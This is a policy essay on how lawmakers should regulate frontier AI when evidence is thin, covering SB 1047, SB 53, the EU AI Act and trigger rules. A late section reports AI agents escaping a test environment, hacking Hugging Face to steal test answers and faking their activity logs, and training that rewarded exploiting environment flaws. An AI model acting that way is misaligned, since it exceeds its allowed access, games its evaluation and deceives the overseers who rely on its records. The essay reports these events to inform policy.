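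The US Surgeon General formally linked smoking to lung cancer in 1964. Two years later the federal government began requiring a one-line warning on each pack that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Tobacco companies had lobbied for it instead of a stronger warning, and they fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on the pack. Much of what they knew became public only through lawsuits. In 1998 the four largest companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general, for payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years.

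The oil industry's evidence concerned future harm. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute told the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's trade association, that carbon dioxide from fuel use could warm the planet, melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's researchers later projected global warming with 63% to 83% accuracy, according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly dismissed such projections as speculative. A Stanford engineer warned the Petroleum Institute's private task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later, in 1980, the institute published a booklet that played down the risks of burning more fossil fuel.

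Casper and colleagues call this the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and also find it in the debates over acid rain and the ozone layer. The ozone case is also an example of early action. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted that chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light. The United States banned most spray cans containing these gases in 1978. British scientists did not report the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica until 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to cut production of the gases. Casper and colleagues quote the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, who write that early ozone research was meant partly to test the prediction and partly "to stimulate action before it was too late to stop".

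The ozone layer seems to me a better precedent for SB 1047 than tobacco, because lawmakers acted on a prediction before anyone had detected the damage. But that prediction was unusually specific. Chemists named the gas and the reactions, which others could check in a laboratory, and said what to measure. The first rule was also fairly cheap to follow, because manufacturers could make sprays without the gas. Warnings about AI are seldom that specific, and a ban on releasing a leading model would cost its developer and users far more.

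Governments can also act too late even when nobody has hidden anything. In the 1970s, computer scientists warned that existing systems were very hard to secure. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Tappan Morris, released the first internet worm, the kind of program Casado cites as a new class of risk. Within a day it compromised 5% to 10% of the machines on the internet. Morris was convicted, but policymakers did not address the underlying weaknesses, which became much harder to fix as the internet grew. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that early design choices can last for decades and that the chance to influence them is temporary. They do not estimate the cost of strict security rules in the 1970s, which might have slowed the growth of a very useful network.

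### Do AI companies resemble tobacco companies?

Casper and colleagues invite readers to guess the sources of three quotations that call for more evidence before action and are hard to tell apart. One is from a cancer doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, another is from a 1990 paper against climate action, and the third is from the letter that Lofgren and other members of Congress sent to Newsom about SB 1047.

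This exercise proves less than it seems to. "We don't know enough yet" was a bad argument about tobacco in 1965 because people did know enough by then, but it would have been good advice to the officials who restricted encryption. The warnings also proved right in every historical case Casper and colleagues list. They do not try to count the false alarms, which we would need to do to judge how suspicious to be of calls for more proof.

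The stronger part of the analogy is that tobacco and oil companies privately had evidence of serious harm and contradicted it in public. Critics would have to show separately that AI companies have done the same, and the Bing Chat incident doesn't show it. Microsoft kept quiet about the causes of an incident that everyone already knew about, which is very different from hiding proof that a product kills people. Bommasani and colleagues, who discuss the tobacco and oil cases at length, say explicitly that they do not mean to suggest AI companies have the same motives.

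By mid-2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had each publicly reported that their models were at or near a level of dangerous ability that called for extra precautions. The equivalent for a tobacco company in 1954 would have been to publish its own studies linking smoking to cancer. Hiscott acknowledges this difference but mentions a cynical explanation, that companies stress the risks to look like the only people who can manage them and so gain influence over their own regulation. That may be true of some executives, but it is too convenient as a general theory because it lets critics treat both silence and warnings as signs of bad faith.

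The information gap does carry over from tobacco to AI. Bommasani and colleagues write that frontier developers know more than anyone else about their models' capabilities and risks. Outsiders can read what a company publishes, but they cannot know what it left out. This is a good reason for compulsory disclosure even if every company is honest, and an honest company should find such a rule easier to accept than a dishonest one would.

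But disclosure would achieve less with AI than it could have with tobacco. Cigarettes were already killing people in large numbers, so the companies' files could confirm the harm, whereas no AI company's files can prove a future catastrophe. A company may have worrying test results and records of near misses, but experts who saw all of them might still disagree about what to do.

### The dispute over undisclosed ties

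Casper and colleagues also criticized the September 2024 paper in which Bommasani and colleagues asked for a high standard of evidence before highly committal policy. The paper listed only universities and research institutes as affiliations, but five of its seventeen authors also had ties to companies that AI rules might affect. Joelle Pineau was vice president of AI research at Meta. The other four had cofounded companies: Fei-Fei Li (World Labs), Percy Liang (Together AI), Ion Stoica (Databricks and Anyscale) and Gaël Varoquaux (the French company :probabl.).

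In October 2024 the authors added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations and that all were expressing personal views. The note did not name the companies, and Casper and his co-authors still thought the paper fell short of ethical standards for an openly political article. In July 2025, a follow-up article by most of the same authors named companies, disclosing the ties of Li, Stoica and Liang, and of some authors Casper and his co-authors had not mentioned, such as Sanjeev Arora, who worked part-time at Meta, and Dawn Song, the founder of Oasis Labs.

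Li's ties also drew attention to Newsom's trajectory analysis, which he had chosen her to help lead. According to Fortune's short profile *Fei-Fei Li*, World Labs raised $230 million in a first round led by Andreessen Horowitz and two other investment firms, and Li had warned in an op-ed that SB 1047 would "harm our budding AI ecosystem". Casado, the Andreessen Horowitz partner who wanted proof of marginal risk before new law, was an early investor in World Labs, according to *Fei-Fei Li*, the page for a podcast by Li, Casado and Torenberg (2025). Brice (2024), in *A16z’s Martin Casado says he doesn’t want to drive the AI regulation*, called him "a particularly forceful voice" among the venture capitalists who opposed the bill.

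Readers deserved to know about these ties in September 2024, but if the ties pushed the group towards inaction, the effect was small. SB 1047 was much more likely to cover Meta than World Labs, which would have had to spend over two-fifths of its $230 million on a single model to pass the bill's $100 million threshold. The paper also favored transparency requirements, which Casado had not asked for. The California report, which Li co-led, recommended disclosure, outside testing and whistleblower protection, and used the tobacco industry as a warning. In any case, the ties don't affect whether more committal rules need stronger evidence.

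### What companies cite when they write to regulators

Companies that ask for evidence-based policy might be expected to provide evidence themselves. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied what businesses and others cite when they comment on AI policy to US federal agencies. One of their concerns was information capture, in which companies gain control over regulators' decisions by submitting large amounts of technical material that others struggle to match.

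The researchers chose 40 dockets, the public files on proposed rules or requests for information, from ten agencies. All were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response. They removed comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and copies from mass campaigns, reducing the total from 13,698 to 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy on comments they had labeled by hand. They then compared types of commenter, adjusting for comment length, repeat comments from the same organization, and differences in how many citations dockets attract.

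A business comment of typical length had about four citations. The other groups compared with businesses as follows:

| Type of commenter | Citations relative to a business comment of equal length | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| University | 2.4 times | 1.7 to 3.3 |
| Civil society | 2.3 times | 1.8 to 3.0 |
| Government | 2.2 times | 1.3 to 3.6 |
| Trade group or coalition | 1.7 times | 1.3 to 2.1 |
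| Individual | 0.6 times | 0.5 to 0.8 |

The gap was widest for research articles, which universities cited about eight times as often as businesses. Businesses mostly cited websites. Tran and colleagues think this conflicts deeply with industry's calls for evidence-based policy, which they describe as a potential delay tactic.

The numbers do not fully support that conclusion. Trade groups also speak for industry, and they cited legal sources about three times as often as businesses did, and government sources about twice as often. Companies may rely on their associations to cite sources. The business category also covers every kind of company that commented, and the study does not check whether those that cited little were the ones demanding evidence. A count of citations also does not measure their quality. A company that describes its own test results in the text may cite nothing and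 still give an agency more information than a comment with thirty footnotes.

Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let companies capture regulators, since businesses did not overwhelm agencies with technical literature. Businesses were also not unusual in citing their own work. Only ten of the 38 organizations that made 55% of all self-citations were businesses. But the study measured what commenters sent, not what agencies did with it, and companies can also use lobbying, the media and testimony to Congress. Tobacco companies, for example, exerted much of their influence through public statements and friendly research organizations, which a study of comments would miss.

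### How far the argument reaches

S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, helped the company delay action on smoking and later regretted it. Casper et al. and Hiscott both quote Green's claim that the demand for scientific proof is "always a formula for inaction and delay". Green thought decisions should be based on what is reasonable in the circumstances. "Always" is too strong, as encryption shows, but the standard is sensible and close to the duty of reasonable care in SB 1047.

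Not all critics of waiting want strict rules immediately. Casper and colleagues accept that limited understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, though not always a decisive one. But they argue that the less lawmakers know, the more they need process rules, because these rules produce information. They list 15 goals for such laws and consider the main downside, some unnecessary paperwork for companies, negligible next to the risks. Transformer also argued for putting a legal framework in place early, because legislation might take another two years once a warning sign had appeared. But it called specific legal limits on dangerous abilities premature, since too little was known about which abilities to look for or how to test for them.

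Skewed evidence and corporate secrecy are therefore good arguments for SB 1047's process rules. They are weaker arguments for its ban on release, which depended on the unreliable tests that Lofgren objected to. The best defense of the ban is that it was narrow, requiring evidence about a particular model but not proof that AI had already caused a disaster.

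## Laws meant to produce the missing evidence

Casper and colleagues think lawmakers' ignorance is a reason to postpone substantive rules, such as bans, but to adopt process rules, such as reporting requirements, sooner. A ban does good only if it targets the right thing, which is less likely when lawmakers know less. Reports are most useful to people who are unsure what to do, because a report helps only if it could change somebody's decision.

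A made-up example shows how this works. Suppose that banning a harmless model would cost society 10 units, allowing a dangerous one would cost 30, and the right decision would cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that the model is dangerous, a legislature that has to decide without further information can expect to lose at least

min(30*p*, 10(1 − *p*))

A perfectly reliable test would reduce this loss to zero, so the formula also gives the most that a test could be worth:

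| Probability that the model is dangerous | Best decision without a test | Most a test could be worth |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Allow | 0.6 units |
| 25% | Either | 7.5 units |
| 90% | Ban | 1 unit |

A test that cost one unit would be well worth requiring at 25% but not at 2%. Real tests are sometimes wrong, which lowers their value. A test is worth nothing if its result arrives after the decision, or if the legislature would decide the same way whatever the result.

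Ignorance also makes process rules harder to write, because lawmakers have to specify what developers must report and can list only the events they have thought of. Casper and his co-authors try to avoid this problem with "risk-agnostic" goals, under which developers would document their models and tests whatever the danger turned out to be.

### The 15 goals

Their 15 goals for such laws fall into four groups according to what each would reveal:

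| What lawmakers would learn | Goals |
|---|---|
| Which models exist and what went into them | Registration with the government; a description of each model's intended uses and basic features; records of computing resources |
| How dangerous a model may be and how well its developer has prepared | The developer's own risk assessments; independent risk assessments; plans to reduce risks; descriptions of security measures; shutdown procedures |
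| What happens once people use it | Monitoring reports after release; incident reports; labels on AI-generated content |
| Whether the other information is true and complete | Government AI institutes; access to the documents for officials and the public; comparison of developers' documents in court; whistleblower protection |

Nine of the 15 are duties to document something. Companies have a legal reason not to write dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a design flaw can count against them in a lawsuit. If the law requires the document, a company can no longer protect itself by not looking for dangers. Courts could then compare developers' documents, and a company that tested less than its rivals would have to explain why.

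When Casper and his co-authors surveyed seven jurisdictions in February 2025, none had provided for such comparisons. The European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals and partly met five. The United States fully met one, by having an AI safety institute, but the researchers were not sure the institute would survive the change of president.

They respond to the objection that these requirements would burden developers by arguing that paperwork is much less of a burden than a ban. They add that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have already promised to do the most demanding things on the list, such as risk assessments. But if a company already runs the tests and publishes the results, a law adds little information as well as little burden. A law adds more information when it makes companies disclose results they would rather keep private, and when it covers companies that never made the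 promise or later drop it.

Others fear that reporting duties will lead step by step to bans and lawsuits. Casper and his co-authors accept that this can happen, but answer that it would happen only because the information had persuaded people, and that a democracy should not avoid learning about the products it uses. That seems right, but information can also mislead. One vivid incident may move legislators more than a thousand uneventful tests that no developer had to report, so a good reporting law would collect the uneventful results too.

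### The California Report

Newsom's advisers also recommended laws that produce evidence, although he had asked them for a trajectory analysis. In explaining the California report's origins, Bommasani and colleagues write only that Newsom wanted help with an effective approach to generative AI, including suitable guardrails.

They begin with what should count as evidence. Medical policy often relies on randomized trials, but they think the methods for testing AI are too immature for such a strict standard. They therefore also accept predictions from theory, computer models and simulations, adversarial tests (people deliberately trying to make a model misbehave) and comparisons with earlier technologies. Alongside tobacco, oil and the internet, they cite pesticide rules, building codes and seat belts as cases where regulation supported both innovation and public trust. This standard is sensible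 for deciding whether a danger deserves attention. Because the history of seat belts can't show how quickly models are getting better at hacking, the standard is less useful for estimating how fast the danger is growing.

Their account of AI's capabilities and risks takes up about four pages and falls well short of a trajectory analysis. They name the abilities that worry them and report that evidence of danger had grown since the veto. But for measurements they rely largely on the developers' own ratings, which each company made with its own tests and scale. They urge policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk but don't estimate it. They give growth rates for inputs rather than abilities. The computation used to train leading models was growing about fourfold a year, and the amount of training data about two and a half times.

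Experts disagreed about whether capabilities would advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, and Bommasani and colleagues, who make no forecast of their own, found partial evidence for all three views. On dangers such as AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, some experts thought serious harm was decades away, while others thought it could come within months.

In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues recommended continuously collecting information from published safety practices, outside tests, whistleblowers and reports of harm, rather than offering a forecast. That may have been the honest answer at the time. But if a large group of experts could not produce a trajectory analysis in nine months, a governor who insisted on one would have had to veto every serious bill. Newsom signed SB 53 without one on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

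### How the seventeen authors' advice changed

The seventeen people who asked for a high evidentiary standard in the September 2024 paper all signed a follow-up article in July 2025. Chayes, Cuéllar and Scott Singer, who had led or written the California report, also signed it.

In 2024, Bommasani and colleagues treated evidence mainly as something policymakers should have before committing to a policy, and their advice on transparency was tentative. In 2025, the enlarged group wanted policy to speed up the production of evidence. They recommended that governments require major AI companies to disclose more about their safety practices, especially to the public. They also wanted governments to encourage testing before release, monitor harm afterwards and, in a new recommendation, protect outside researchers from legal action. Researchers who test a model's safeguards often have to break the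 company's terms of service, so they risk a ban or a lawsuit.

The 2025 article does not use the phrase "high evidentiary standard" and instead warns that calls for evidence have sometimes served to justify inaction, giving tobacco and oil as examples. Casper and colleagues had made the same criticism five months earlier, partly with the 2024 paper in mind.

The change is smaller than it looks. The 2024 paper already favored transparency requirements and early warnings, and none of the group's 2025 recommendations goes as far as a ban on release. In 2025 the group left out the principle that heavier rules need stronger evidence, but did not withdraw it or explain the omission. The main difference is what the group would have governments do while evidence is thin. An opponent of new laws could quote the 2024 paper in favor of waiting, but in 2025 the group wrote that policymakers "should not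 remain idle".

### What the new laws require

Wiener already had a bill in progress. Three weeks after the California report came out, he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was extending SB 53 to follow its recommendations. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the same number as in SB 1047, but most of the duties fall only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must:

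- write and publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and, in the words of a California Assembly committee, "comply with" it;
- publish a report with each new frontier model that summarizes their risk assessments and says what part outside evaluators played;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of their models, normally every three months;
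- report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, or to the authorities within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

Under SB 53, smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents. The law does not include SB 1047's annual audits, shutdown requirement or ban on release. It protects some whistleblowers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large.

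Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. The legislature had passed a stricter version in June, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law close to SB 53. New York gives developers less time to report than California does (72 hours) and sets higher fines for repeat violations.

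The European Union's AI Act covers many more models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models that pose a systemic risk must also test them, reduce the risks, secure the models and report serious incidents. Senator Scott Wiener's office pointed out in a September 2025 press release, *What They Are Saying*, that European developers disclose their safety plans privately to a government agency, whereas SB 53 requires less detail but makes it public.

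| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Models covered** | Above 10²⁶ operations | Above 10²⁶ operations | All general-purpose models, with extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ |
| **Time to report an incident** | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| **Maximum fine** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
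| **Updating** | A state department recommends new definitions every year from 2027 | A new state office reports every year and can write rules | The European Commission can change the threshold |
| **Start** | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties in August 2025, fines a year later |

California's SB 53 has a weaker process for updating its definitions than SB 1047, the bill Newsom vetoed. SB 1047 would have had a state agency reset the compute threshold itself, whereas SB 53 only lets the Department of Technology recommend changes, which the legislature must then pass. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General redefine which developers count as large.

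On the day Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a federal law that would have gone further. Under their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, the Department of Energy would test advanced models for dangers such as loss of control and use as weapons. A developer who released a model without taking part would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Within about a year, the department would use what it learned to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress.

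The senators wanted to run the tests first and base lasting rules on the results. But their proposal was stricter than SB 53, because developers could not release a model without joining the program. In September 2026 the news site Mission Local noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law.

### What the laws had yielded by late 2026

California had officially published very little. Its first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, 2027, according to a state list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. *SB 53* exempts the incident reports themselves from the state's public records law. At a hearing on August 10, 2026, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". New York's law had not yet taken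 effect, and the European Commission had only just gained the power to fine developers.

The hearing was about an incident that the law's supporters would have expected the law to cover. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents built on two of its models had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers to the test. An official from the Office of Emergency Services told the legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, wrote that the hack would not have triggered a report in New York or Illinois either.

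Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain why in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. All three states define a critical safety incident identically, in four categories. Three of the categories require actual harm, at least a bodily injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out and shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

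When Arnold and Llerena wrote, nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after the official had spoken, two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, published an investigation. According to Mission Local, METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs. This makes it easier to argue that the agents deceived OpenAI, but it is still debatable whether the theft of test answers shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena object that such questions often can't be settled without the information that a report is supposed to provide.

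A report would not have contained much anyway, because it only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the developer was using the model internally. Arnold and Llerena list what a policymaker would want to know, including how hard it was to escape from the test environment, what instructions the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warning signs.

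Wiener told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the hack. He may be right, because the bill's definition of a safety incident included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. But the incident also had to demonstrably increase the risk of a critical harm, a condition much like the one in doubt under SB 53. The bill's audits would probably have made more difference, since an independent auditor would have checked OpenAI's compliance every year, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

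The public learned about the hack in other ways. Hugging Face reported an attack on July 16, and OpenAI said five days later that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI staff gave more details at a security conference in Las Vegas (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood to investigate. It limited them to 18 days of activity, although it had noticed irregularities as early as May. The investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had handled the incident. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their own systems had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' computers. SB 53 did not cover those incidents either, according to Mission Local.

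OpenAI deserves some credit for this openness. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company's own investigation found evidence that training may have reinforced the behavior, because models were sometimes rewarded after exploiting flaws in their environment. But a law adds little if it produces evidence only when a company volunteers it. Arnold and Llerena warn that when disclosure is voluntary, the companies that disclose the most will attract the most scrutiny.

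Published frameworks gave outsiders a standard to check companies against. In February 2026, the website Intelligibberish reported an allegation that OpenAI had released a model without following its own framework. According to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, OpenAI's defense was that the criteria were ambiguous. A duty to comply may be hard to enforce if a company writes vague criteria and interprets them itself. After the hack, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation, and Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena. Alabama is not one of the three states with a frontier AI law, so attorneys general evidently have other ways to demand information once they know what to ask about.

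The reporting law did not end the debate. Chen (2026), in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, reported that OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, wanted SB 53 amended "to expand safeguards". In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety plans, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

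The recommendations came out in November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline standards, require independent testing at every stage of a model's development, widen incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. The state could also cap the use of AI to design its successors. Alondra Nelson, who had signed both the 2024 paper and the 2025 paper that followed it, was one of four outside experts who advised on the recommendations.

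Newsom's office justified the stronger rules by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws in outside systems. So evidence did move him, as Casper and colleagues had hoped, but the best-known incidents had not come to light through SB 53's reporting system.

### Whether the information could show a trend

Suppose that SB 53 had worked perfectly and the state had received every report it was due. A legislator might still misread the numbers, because the count of incidents depends on several things at once:

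reported incidents = amount of use × incidents per use × share detected × share reportable

If people used AI agents twice as much and developers detected half of all incidents instead of a quarter, the number of reports would quadruple even if the models were no more dangerous. But if the law defines incidents narrowly, counting only injuries and deceptions with catastrophic implications, the state may receive no reports for years while near misses become more common. An annual summary can't show whether the danger per use is rising unless it includes the amount of use or the number of tests that passed without trouble.

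The reports that developers publish with each model contain more information, but they are hard to compare because each developer can choose its own tests and change them from one model to the next. The reports show when a company thinks its model has reached a level of danger that the company defined itself. This is a useful warning, but it doesn't let anyone measure how fast an ability is growing across the industry.

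The confidential summaries of internal use may be SB 53's most valuable documents, because developers use their strongest models internally before releasing them. The models that hacked Hugging Face included one not yet available to the public. But the duty covers only summaries of "any assessments" a developer makes, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have an incentive to assess less if a reporting duty depends on an assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it. They also criticize states for restricting their own freedom to share what they learn about internal use, since the federal government is better equipped to judge national security threats.

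SB 53 can therefore supply some of the data for a trajectory analysis, but not enough to support one by late 2026. Researchers would need results from the same tests on successive models, including unreleased ones, and a record of how the tests changed and how often nothing went wrong. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring regular reports on unreleased models, lowering the threshold for reporting incidents, and letting an agency change what developers must report as it learns more. These proposals would fix much of the problem. A wider definition of a reportable incident should be acceptable to most developers as long as a report takes only a few sentences, and the state could ask for more detail in the few cases that seem to need it.

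Even the designers of the California approach think it needs more. Scott Singer, a lead writer of the California report, also led the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), whose contributors describe SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. They want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models, and to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. Cuéllar, one of the contributors, has since joined Anthropic, and another has moved to the state office that receives the incident reports. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for prescriptive rules.

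Independent testing at every stage, which California proposed in November, would contribute more to a trajectory analysis if the testers used common methods. The Hawley-Blumenthal program could contribute the most, because a single federal agency could give every developer's models the same tests year after year. The agency would have to keep old tests in use long enough to compare generations of models, while adding new tests as the old ones became too easy.

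## Rules that take effect when set evidence appears

Running the same tests on every new model would show a trend, but someone would still have to decide how to respond to a bad result. A trigger rule sets the response in advance. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or even further development until they are. Holden Karnofsky wrote it at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, after helping to develop the idea in 2023. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest, through her, in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He now works at Anthropic on the design of its trigger rules, according to *Holden Karnofsky*, a short profile from the Berkman Klein Center.

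### Building a trigger rule

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the training to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that could guide a beginner through the work would remove that protection.

Karnofsky defines a capability threshold, which he calls a tripwire, by how much a model could help someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months to spend, but no relevant expertise. A model reaches the tripwire if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. He suggests 10% as a possible figure. The definition is this specific because a general rule against "dangerous knowledge" would cover textbooks, which would make it useless.

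Researchers can't directly test how much a model would help someone make a weapon, because the experiment would involve making weapons. They could instead ask volunteers to carry out similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, but this is slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of a future model and advise beginners by chat. That would show where beginners get stuck and how much advice helps, and the transcripts could supply questions for quicker tests. The most common method in 2024 was to ask a model questions about chemistry and biology. Answering these is much easier than advising a weapon-maker, so a model that does badly is probably not a competent adviser, but doing well doesn't establish that a model is one.

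Developers can allow for the time it takes to build safeguards by setting the alarm below the capability level that worries them. The size of this buffer should depend on how fast models are improving. If safeguards take a year to build and models advance one level every six months, the alarm has to go off two levels early. A trigger rule therefore still requires trajectory analysis, because someone who badly underestimates the rate of progress will set the alarm too high.

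Under Karnofsky's safeguards, the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined person from getting the advice, and it must store the weights so that terrorists are highly unlikely to obtain them. Secure storage matters because anyone who has the weights can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. A team of testers can check the first condition by trying to get around the safeguards and approving them only if every attempt fails.

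In 2024 the companies themselves decided whether a model had reached the threshold, though some promised to involve their boards and outside auditors. Karnofsky thought this was acceptable for early experiments but not in the long run, and wrote that developers should eventually face stricter rules than they would choose for themselves. He imagined that the methods might be ready for regulators in about two years, which would be late 2026.

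Transformer wrote that governments could either make companies write and follow their own trigger rules, as SB 1047 would have done, or write the rules themselves. It preferred the first option, partly because of reports that OpenAI had rushed its safety tests under competitive pressure.

### Agreement without a shared forecast

One legislator might think a model will be able to act as an expert weapons adviser within a year, while another thinks this is decades away, if it ever happens. They will disagree about almost any restriction that applies today, but both can accept that such a model would need safeguards. If a rule requires safeguards only once tests show this ability, the first legislator expects them to take effect soon, and the second expects developers to pay for little more than the tests.

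Transformer called this approach "worldview-agnostic" and offered it as an answer to the demand for evidence-based policy, since no restriction applies until the evidence appears. It resembles the blueprint of conditions and responses that Bommasani and colleagues asked for in 2024. Transformer also proposed a good test of sincerity, which is to ask people who want evidence before regulation what evidence would lead them to act. Newsom named no such evidence when he vetoed SB 1047.

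Trigger rules avoid disagreements about timing but not other disagreements. Karnofsky grants that tight controls on laboratory materials might make these weapons infeasible even for someone with expert advice. In that case, a threshold based on the quality of a model's advice would be misplaced. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the effort into such controls. A legislator who accepted the rule because the threshold seemed remote will also have a reason to dispute the test once a model passes it.

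*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a promise that someone might have made in 2020 to pause AI development if models appeared to deceive people or to fake agreement with their developers' aims. The post argues that models have since done or nearly done everything the promise listed, and that no company has paused. It proposes that developers act as if they had made the promise.

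This is not quite fair to the companies, because the post picks its triggers in hindsight and no company had agreed to them. Karnofsky warned that the thresholds of 2024 might soon look ill-conceived. But when a company moves a threshold, outsiders often can't tell whether the company learned something or found the old threshold inconvenient. It would help if companies had to publish their reasons for each threshold when they set it, so that others could later check whether those reasons had changed.

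Trigger rules also don't suit every danger. Karnofsky recommends them for a small number of distinct, preventable catastrophes. For harms that build up through many small incidents, he thinks societies may have to rely on noticing and reacting. Three months later, in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024), he proposed six capabilities that might deserve a trigger.

### Claude Opus 4: "not ruled out" and "shown"

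Anthropic acted on its own trigger rule on May 22, 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into safety levels, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. The third level, ASL-3, was for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 was that capable, but it applied the ASL-3 safeguards because, it said, it could not clearly rule this out as it had done for every earlier model. It ruled out the need for the next level, and it released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, the same day without ASL-3 safeguards.

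Some made-up numbers show how far "not ruled out" can be from "shown". Take Karnofsky's 10% figure, and suppose that untrained volunteers attempt a harmless version of the task with a model's help. If statisticians accept a 5% chance of error in each direction, they can draw these conclusions from the number of volunteers who succeed:

| Volunteers | Rules out a 10% chance of success | Settles nothing | Shows a chance above 10% |
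|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No possible result | 0 to 4 successes | 5 or more |
| 50 | 0 or 1 success | 2 to 9 | 10 or more |
| 200 | 0 to 12 successes | 13 to 27 | 28 or more |

If all 20 volunteers in a trial fail, each could still have had a 10% chance of success, because at that rate everyone would fail about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Larger trials help, but they still leave a wide range of inconclusive results. Those results lead to safeguards if the developer has to rule out the danger, but not if a regulator has to show it. For models close to the threshold, the burden of proof may therefore matter more than the test result.

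The better standard depends on what the rule requires. With the losses assumed earlier (30 units for allowing a dangerous model, 10 for banning a harmless one), a ban is worthwhile only if the probability of danger is above 25%. If a filter would remove the danger and cause a loss of only one unit when the model is harmless, it is worthwhile at any probability above about 3%.

Anthropic's safeguards were more like the filter. Other AI systems monitored conversations and blocked help with a limited set of weapons-related tasks, and the company tightened security around the model's weights. Customers could still use Opus 4 for nearly everything else, so it made sense to act on a suspicion. In July 2025, OpenAI similarly applied its safeguards for high biological capability to ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, without definitive evidence that they were needed.

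Failure to rule out a dangerous capability would be a very bad standard for banning a model. Karnofsky writes that it will probably "never be possible to fully rule out" that a model has such a capability, because someone may later find a better way to draw it out. A legislature that banned every model whose developer couldn't prove it safe might ban all of them. This fits the principle of Bommasani and colleagues that more committal policies need stronger evidence. A single trigger rule can apply that principle by requiring light safeguards on weak evidence and burdensome ones only on strong evidence.

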